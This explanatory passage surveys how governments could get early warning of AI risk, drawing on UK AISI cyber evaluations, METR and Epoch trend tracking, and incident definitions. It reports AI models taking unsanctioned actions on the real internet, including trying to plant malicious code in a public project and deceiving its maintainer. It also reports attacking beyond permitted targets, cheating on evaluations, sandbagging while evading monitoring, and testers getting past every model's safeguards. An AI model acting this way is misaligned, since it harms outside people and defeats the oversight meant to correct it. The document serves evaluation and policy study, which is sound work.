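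### From a score to a warning

Evaluators start with a task suite, a fixed set of problems that stand in for a dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a "narrow" suite of self-contained hacking exercises and several cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. Somebody then has to set a threshold, the score at which a government or company should act. In chemistry and biology, AISI compares models with their developers' own risk thresholds. It is not known to have a threshold of its own that would oblige it to warn ministers.

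By repeating the same tests on each new model, evaluators can fit a trend. If models can now complete tasks of length *h*, and that length doubles every *D* months, they will reach a longer length *H* after *t* months, where

t = D × log₂(H/h)

In May 2026, AISI published its cyber trend in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The paper estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Suppose a government wanted hospitals to strengthen their defences before models could do eight-hour tasks as reliably. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or nearly five doublings. The hospitals would have about 39 months if the length of tasks models can do this reliably doubles every 8 months, or 23 months if it doubles every 4.7.

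UK AISI estimated those doubling times in November 2025 and February 2026, and both estimates proved too long. By May, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more.

Even a correct trend does not show how much harm to expect. UK AISI said its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular threshold, or how it would perform against defended real-world systems. Scientists have good reason not to extend a curve based on a handful of models. But a minister planning for hospitals has to make that kind of estimate, and knows less about the models than the institute's staff.

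### UK AISI's cyber results

AISI shared its results mainly with government and AI companies until December 2025, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. For the full Trends Report, testers repeated most tasks ten times for each model. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by 2025 they completed about half. The length of cyber tasks they could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months, and called that doubling time an upper bound.

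The Trends Report also found that every frontier model the institute was then testing gave better advice on failed laboratory experiments than human experts did. The best success rate on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from about 5% to 60% in two years. Safeguards had improved unevenly. Testers took ten minutes to get round one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get round those of another model released six months later, but they found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

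The institute said these results should not be read as a forecast. Its parent department, DSIT, added in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that they were not meant as policy recommendations.

AISI kept its faster estimate, a doubling time of 4.7 months, internal from February until May. It covers only the period since late 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason step by step, while the published data behind the earlier estimate went back to 2023. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the choice of starting date. Leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's measurements of software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI said it could not yet tell whether they marked a new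 trend.

The cyber ranges are closer to a real attack because the model has to combine many skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step corporate network range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3.

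Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version was twice as good. Three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. A second company's model finished the range within weeks of the first, which matters more. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI saw hacking ability increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, watching only for models that companies have trained to hack will not give governments early warning.

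On 1 December UK AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute was more willing to comment on the future this time, and found "currently no evidence" that the acceleration since April would slow down, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

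### What models do without being told

A model that can attack a network when instructed may never do so on its own. UK AISI got unexpected evidence about what models do uninstructed in late July 2026, during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. Its staff did 122 runs across seven models, with open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

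In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it thought human vigilance had only narrowly prevented harm in several cases.

Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity, and later agents found and used things an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the model to believe it could not finish the task within the rules. UK AISI said it could not estimate how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

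The institute then built simulations to look for similar behaviour. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after the testers rewrote the instructions to state clearly which systems it could attack, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). No real system was at risk, and the filters meant to block such attacks were off. UK AISI had turned an unplanned incident into a repeatable test, which it can now use to warn of the same failure in each new model. It acknowledged that spotting kinds of failure nobody has yet seen remains unsolved.

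### The American centre's evaluations

The American centre's published evaluations mostly compared one model with another. In late 2024 it and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and compared them with earlier models. In September 2025, after the change of administration, the centre concluded that Chinese models from DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance and were less secure.

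The two institutes reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their preliminary assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models on cyber skills. AISI published the assessment in July 2026, during the halt on the centre's own assessments, so at least one joint result still reached the public.

A finding that an open-weight model trails the American models could support a warning, even though it sounds reassuring, because the gap suggests how soon anyone may be able to download today's leading capabilities. The length of the gap depends on the test. In July the AI Security Institute found that one open-weight model matched a closed model from February on narrow cyber tasks, but only one from the previous November on longer attack simulations. By this measure, a government would have more time to prepare for sustained attacks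 than for simple ones.

One American test led directly to a warning. In 2025 the centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's staff first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI could act on this finding, but it concerned one product, and the government would not have learned much from it about how the most advanced AI was developing.

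### Scores that are too low or too high

UK AISI deliberately uses a token limit that makes its cyber trend understate what models can do. On the narrow suite, each model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that it reads or writes) per task. On the ranges, the institute allows up to 100 million and expects that scores would rise further with more. It keeps the lower limit because without it models succeed too often to calculate a time horizon, and because the limit lets it compare models from different years.

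This reply is reasonable for a research series, but a minister needs to know more than how models rank. UK AISI itself has found that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so the doubling time depends partly on a choice the testers made. Scores also depend on the software around a model, and in one experiment two weeks of work on that software raised a model's score by nearly ten percentage points.

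A failed test is weak evidence of safety. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish UK AISI's second range, a simulation involving industrial equipment, and the institute cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacks on such equipment. By May, about a month later, the newer version had finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. In the Zero Energy test, a set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. UK AISI found in July that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that cheats can pass a test without having the skill being tested. The institute has since released a tool that helps evaluators trace what an agent did and check their interpretation of it. It also plans to correct the Zero Energy range and test models from starting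 points outside and inside the network.

### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. For the Trends Report, the institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. The institute's detection methods also became less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a more recent OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers told it to evade monitoring. This shows that the model can sandbag, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

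Awareness of a test can distort results the other way if a model behaves worse because it thinks nobody real will suffer. UK AISI named this as the main limitation of its September simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied the problem in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by recreating the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

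The researchers then edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model's attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 targeted real people, and a mistaken belief that nobody will be hurt does not protect them. But a rate measured in a simulation is still not a forecast for ordinary use. The 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra is best read as a sign that it is more prone to this failure than its predecessors.

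### Suites that run out of hard tasks

Evaluators also struggle to write tests as fast as models learn to pass them. The longest task in the narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Once a model completes all six, evaluators can tell that its time horizon is long but can't use the suite to measure it.

UK AISI's main response has been to build harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used the range, and its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Even at the February doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks models can handle more than doubles in the five months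 it takes to build such a range, so testers have to aim well beyond what the best current model can do.

The failed prediction made it clear to the institute that progress had been faster than it expected, which another rise on a familiar graph might not have done. If UK AISI published such predictions in advance and said whom it would alert if one failed, each new range could also trigger a warning.

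### Simulated and real networks

The range that Mythos Preview finished in April had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, and promised harder ranges. It partly delivered on this with Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. The models' safeguards were also off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a modern company.

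Not all of these differences make a simulation easier than the real world. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, said the Zero Energy network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The test is therefore most informative about organisations with weak security and nobody watching their networks, which are also the least likely to read a technical report.

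### Which publications were warnings

An alarming measurement is not yet a warning, which also needs a judgement of possible harm and someone able to act on it.

| Publication | Judgement about harm | Who could act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US flaw report on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | An attacker could take over users' sessions | OpenAI | Private warning |
| Trends Report, December 2025 | None on likelihood or timing of harm | Nobody in particular | Measurement |
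| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It can attack weakly defended networks, and more such models are likely | Organisations, through better basic security | Warning |
| Cyber doubling times, May 2026 | British organisations will face risks in the coming months | Organisations | Warning |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None in its main finding, that the model trails American ones | Nobody in particular | Measurement |
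| Incident report, August 2026 | Similar behaviour could become more common | Evaluators, developers and organisations | Warning |
| GPT-6 Astra simulations, September 2026 | The behaviour is "possible" outside a simulation | Developers, by implication | Borderline |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Attack capability is probably greater than the test showed | Organisations, through the cyber agency | Warning |

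The April verdict matches press coverage at the time, such as Computing's article *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The May publication is a weaker case because it was presented as a study of trends. The AI minister was blunter about the same results, saying the advances were "already starting to translate into real risks", according to an article reposted on longform.social.

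The September result is borderline because "possible" could mean one chance in three or one in a thousand. UK AISI did suggest precautions, saying that developers might need extra monitoring and tighter isolation of their agents, but a developer could not tell from this how urgent they were.

None of the four publications from 2026 that count as warnings estimates the probability of serious harm. This matters little for most of their advice, which was to improve ordinary security. But a minister considering a more disruptive step, such as taking a public service offline, would need an estimate.

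The directors' letter to the prime minister in November went further than any of the test reports. According to Inc. Russia, they warned that using AI to build new models could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, and that there was no reliable evidence that existing safety measures would control more powerful systems. The directors drew on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as on their own tests. They acknowledged that much of this evidence came from the companies' internal estimates, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

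Zero Energy shows how two bodies can divide the work of turning a measurement into a warning. UK AISI gave the prime minister its findings before his public statement on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. When the institute published them the next day, the cyber agency told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to disconnect systems that did not need the internet. It is less clear who would turn a finding that AI agents had become harder to control into advice, since a company or hospital can do little to protect itself from that risk. The planned National Agentic Security Unit could do this if the government extended its role beyond incidents.

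## Trend trackers outside government

Trend tracking follows the same quantity across many models, usually for years, to find out whether its growth has sped up or slowed, whereas an evaluation shows what one model can do at one time. UK AISI does some of this with its cyber tests, but the best-known trackers of general AI progress are two non-profits, Epoch AI and METR. Their work matters to governments because most plans are based on an assumed pace of progress. If ministers think they have two years to prepare for a dangerous capability and the pace then doubles, they have only one year.

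### How Epoch builds its index

A single benchmark can't track a long trend, because almost every 2022 model would have scored zero on a test hard enough for this year's models, and almost every new model now gets full marks on a test that suited the 2022 ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch borrowed the method from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. If some pupils sat both papers, examiners can use their marks to work out which was harder and then put everyone on one scale.

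Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

A model should score 50% when its capability equals a benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that level. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of about 145. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

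Epoch uses only benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, with a range of plausible values for each. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A minister therefore cannot tell from a score of 160 whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The index is better at showing whether frontier progress is speeding up.

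### Twenty months to notice an acceleration

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress among the 17 models that set a new record on release between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted one straight line to their scores, then two lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best-fitting date was 8 April 2024. Record scores rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

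A trend line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch penalised the bent line for its extra parameters. The bent line still scored better, by about 13.5 to 1 on one standard measure and 5.7 to 1 on a stricter one. Across 2,000 random resamplings of the data, it scored better 90% of the time on the first measure and about 80% on the second. The evidence for an acceleration is fairly strong, but its date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

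Epoch's analysis is undated, but the newest model in its data came out on 17 December 2025, so Epoch cannot have reported the acceleration before then. That is at least 20 months after the best estimate of when the acceleration began. If it began at the end of the interval around that estimate, the delay was still about 16 months.

Much of this delay was unavoidable, because a change of slope starts out tiny. An extra 7 points a year puts the frontier only 1.8 points above the old line after three months and about 3.6 points after six. Record-setting models typically fall about three points above or below Epoch's fitted lines anyway. The uncertainty in a slope (its standard error) is

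standard error = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

where *s* is the usual scatter, *t* is each model's release date in years and *t̄* is the average date. Each new model helps twice, by adding a point and by lengthening the period. If *s* is 3 and a record-setting model arrives every two months, the standard error is about 8 points a year after six months, 3.4 after a year and 1.7 after 20 months. A change of 7 points is invisible at six months, just about detectable after a year and clear after 20 months. And this is generous to the analysts, because it assumes that they already know the old slope and when the bend came.

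The rest of the delay came from waiting for strong evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025), the paper in which METR introduced its time horizon, raised the possibility that progress had accelerated since 2024. A government could reasonably have taken an easy precaution on the basis of that possibility, nine months before Epoch's test confirmed the acceleration.

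The method also affects the date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later data. Three of four measures of capability showed an acceleration. The best explanation was that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, did not show an acceleration. Epoch cautioned that the other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models more easily.

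In its latest analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI dates the faster trend from the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months later than the original estimate. Frontier models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cyber security to attempt over a hundred tasks, and for most tasks it uses the average time of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs. Staff check the runs for cheating and fit a curve that links the length of a task to the model's chance of success. A simple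 way to write the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>k</sup>)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The model should then succeed 80% of the time on 30-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

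The 80% horizon interests anyone worried about reliable attacks, but it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) points out that this curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and calculates the doubling time from the slope. From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the growth in a year from tenfold to seventeenfold.

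Outsiders have since tested how far these figures depend on METR's choices. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post from late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

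An error of this kind multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, so it does not change the doubling time, but it does change the estimated date when a model will cross a particular threshold. With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 moves that date by nearly five months in either direction. METR's chart is therefore more reliable as evidence that progress is fast than as a guide to how long a government has before a threshold is crossed.

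*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a different problem, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In METR's older figures, the time horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and part of that apparent growth may have come from the easier range. This cannot explain the later growth in the harder range, where the time horizon doubled about every four months and had reached nearly five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 by November 2025.

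The sharpest criticism of METR's chart comes from Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at those companies than the chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs. The criticism is a strong reason not to use the chart to predict unemployment, but a weaker reason not to use it to watch for cyber-attacks, because an attacker can try many times and can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

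### When models outgrow the tasks

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A chart by Globaia puts the model at roughly 17 hours, but the extra hour means little because it falls in the range METR called unreliable.

The trouble is that a horizon is only well measured if the model fails a good number of tasks. With *k* at 1, the formula for the curve can be rearranged as

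h = t × p / (1 − p)

If METR based its estimate on only five tasks of about 16 hours each, a model that solved three would have a horizon of 24 hours, and one that solved four would have a horizon of 64 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that one extra success would look like almost six months of progress. METR fits its curve to all its tasks, which makes the estimate more stable, but the long tasks still have the most influence on estimates for the best models.

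Estimates were already very uncertain below the ceiling. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the older set of tasks, counted only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths and pointed out that many of them were cyber security and machine-learning exercises, which companies train their models to do anyway.

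A lower limit such as "at least 16 hours" is alarming, but it cannot show whether progress has sped up, because the next model may get the same reading whether it is slightly better or ten times better. In May, METR's chart stopped being able to show whether progress was speeding up, just as UK AISI was finding that two new models had far exceeded its own cyber trend.

On 20 November METR published its answer, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker where success takes judgement. For example,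 when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tasks make the measure more realistic, but they cost more to run because staff have to judge the answers. They also make the results harder to summarize, because a government that wants to know how soon AI could do AI research now needs at least two trends, one for work that a computer can check and another for work that needs human judgment.

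Epoch's index is less limited by benchmark ceilings, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks and link them to the old ones through models that have taken both. But the index includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. If a new model scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark, Epoch could not include it until someone had written harder ones.

### A look inside Anthropic

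Trackers that rely on public models have a further delay because companies use new models internally before releasing them. In 2026 METR avoided this delay at one company. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing staff and studying data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

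METR concluded in its report of 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, again with wide uncertainty. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

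Epoch's public data did not show this acceleration. On 1 September the highest score was still 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June, while the trend line had reached about 165. The data also excluded Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. Both findings can be true, since one company can speed up without changing the pace of the whole frontier. But METR reported this acceleration about 13 months after it began, compared with at least 20 months for the one in 2024, and internal data probably helped.

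As a condition of the access, Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR said that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Globaia adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

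METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further than the report's main findings, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. This is close to a warning with a trigger, but Anthropic chose the threshold itself, and no government has promised to act when a company crosses it.

### Who pays and who can stop publication

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A company that dislikes METR's findings therefore has no fee to withhold, but it can stop cooperating. In May METR (2026) nonetheless criticised Anthropic, finding that the evidence in the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support that part's conclusion. Anthropic gave METR access again three months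 later.

Epoch has had closer financial ties to the companies it tracks. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, and its safety researchers helped write it, though Epoch owns the index outright. Google DeepMind also commissioned an Epoch report on AI in 2030.

An arrangement with OpenAI did more damage. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a strong result on the test, and later admitted that it should have been more open. This does not show that anyone altered a score, and one compromised test would have a limited effect on an index of 41 benchmarks. But a warning body needs people to believe it when its message is most inconvenient, and an undisclosed sponsor makes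 that harder.

Both groups can publish without asking a minister. METR's policy is to release a time horizon once the model is public and it has an estimate it can stand behind. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR can start early if a company gives it access before release. Its update log and Epoch's list of release dates show how long the public actually waited for figures on leading models:

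| Model | Released | Time horizon published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
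| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

The median wait was 25 days. METR can publish within a day but often takes weeks, and in May it still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Too few staff probably explains this more than secrecy does, since METR says it has limited capacity and skips some models. Under the policy, a worrying result on an unreleased model may also have to wait until the model's public release.

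Epoch AI is quicker with short pieces. According to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), it published 36 brief data studies and 37 commentaries in 2025, or about one piece every five days.

Stanford HAI's AI Index follows a much slower, yearly timetable. The technical chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), published in April, reviewed advances made in 2023, so some of its news was more than 15 months old. The report is useful to a minister who wants a broad view of the field, but it is far too slow to alert anyone to a change in the pace of progress.

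None of the three addresses its work to anyone in government. METR (2025) wrote in a progress report that its work would feed into "company risk management and government risk tracking", but it named no official who must read it. Epoch publishes for anyone interested.

A government could supply the missing step itself with figures Epoch already publishes. Epoch gives a 90% prediction interval for the score of the next record-setting model. For the end of 2026, the interval runs from 166 to 176. An official could brief a minister whenever a new model scores above it. If the old trend still held, about one record in twenty would do so by chance. At the recent rate of about seven records a year, that means a false alarm roughly every three years. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the frontier would pass the top of the interval in about six months.

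## Incident monitoring and incident reporting

Tests and trend lines give governments an idea of what AI models could do, and incident reports add evidence of what AI has already done in the outside world. Some reports come from monitors that collect news stories, and others come from developers, which certain laws require to report their own failures. Lawmakers expect these reports to serve partly as warnings. One aim of the EU's reporting rules is to detect risks early, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, also lists "early warning for authorities" among the purposes.

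### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD counts near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, as hazards.

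In October 2026 three American agencies (NIST, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA) published narrower incident definitions for AI agents. According to the National Law Review, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and so gets round its operator's rules or safeguards. A "near-miss" stops short of that but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker tricks the agent with hidden commands, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so those actions do not count as a control incident.

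| Event | OECD term | American term |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks out of its test environment and harms nobody | Hazard | Control incident |
| Staff stop an agent just before it breaks out | Hazard | Near-miss |
| A criminal tricks an agent into stealing customers' data | Incident | Neither |
| A fraudster clones a voice to rob a pensioner | Incident | Neither |

The American terms are more useful for warning about loss of control, because a control incident can happen without hurting anyone. The OECD's terms cover many more dangers, but they put an escaped agent in the same broad category as any event that might cause harm.

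### What past harm can predict

Counting incidents works well for harms that happen often and grow steadily. If a country records 100, 150 and 225 voice-cloning frauds in three successive quarters, officials can expect well over 300 in the fourth and warn the banks. Reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories about AI failures, rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, according to TIME, and the first ten months of 2025 had more reports than all of 2024. Scams using faked audio and video contributed to the rise.

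A disaster that has never happened leaves no such trail. Suppose that disasters of some kind occur at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is

e<sup>−λT</sup>

With λ = 1 and T = 3, the chance of seeing no incidents is about 5%. Three years without an incident are therefore only just enough to rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an average rate of one incident a year. This assumes a constant rate, but newer models can do things that the models of three years ago could not.

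Near misses can help because they are more common than serious incidents. Suppose one near miss in 50 turns into a serious incident, and near misses rise from 20 in one quarter to 40 in the next. An analyst who sees both figures has good reason to think the danger has grown. The expected number of serious incidents rises only from 0.4 to 0.8, so an analyst who counts only serious incidents has a 30% chance of seeing none in either quarter.

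Near misses can warn of a disaster only if they share its causes. Repeated escapes by agents from test environments are reasonable evidence about a larger loss of control. But someone who tries and fails to design a virus with a chatbot does so in private, and the developer's logs may be the only record.

### The OECD's observatory

The OECD's Recommendation on AI, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, sets out non-binding principles for governments and developers. It instructs an OECD committee to monitor how governments apply the principles and to provide a forum where governments can share their experience. The AI Policy Observatory supports this work. Its mandate is therefore to monitor policy and gather evidence, and it has not been assigned to warn about AI models.

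The Observatory's policy database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Officials in each country can add entries, which OECD analysts then update. In July 2025, the analysts updated the entry for the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025). A minister who receives a warning can use the database to see what other governments have done about a similar problem.

The OECD's trial capability indicators, designed to compare AI with human abilities, come closer to tracking danger. They cover nine abilities, such as language and problem solving, each on a scale of five levels. A model can improve a great deal within one level, so the indicators are too coarse to show a sudden change in the pace of progress.

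In November 2024, the OECD's expert group on AI futures published a list of ten priority risks, including more sophisticated cyber-attacks and races between developers that lead them to neglect safety. Such a list helps governments decide what to study, but not when to act.

### From a news story to an entry

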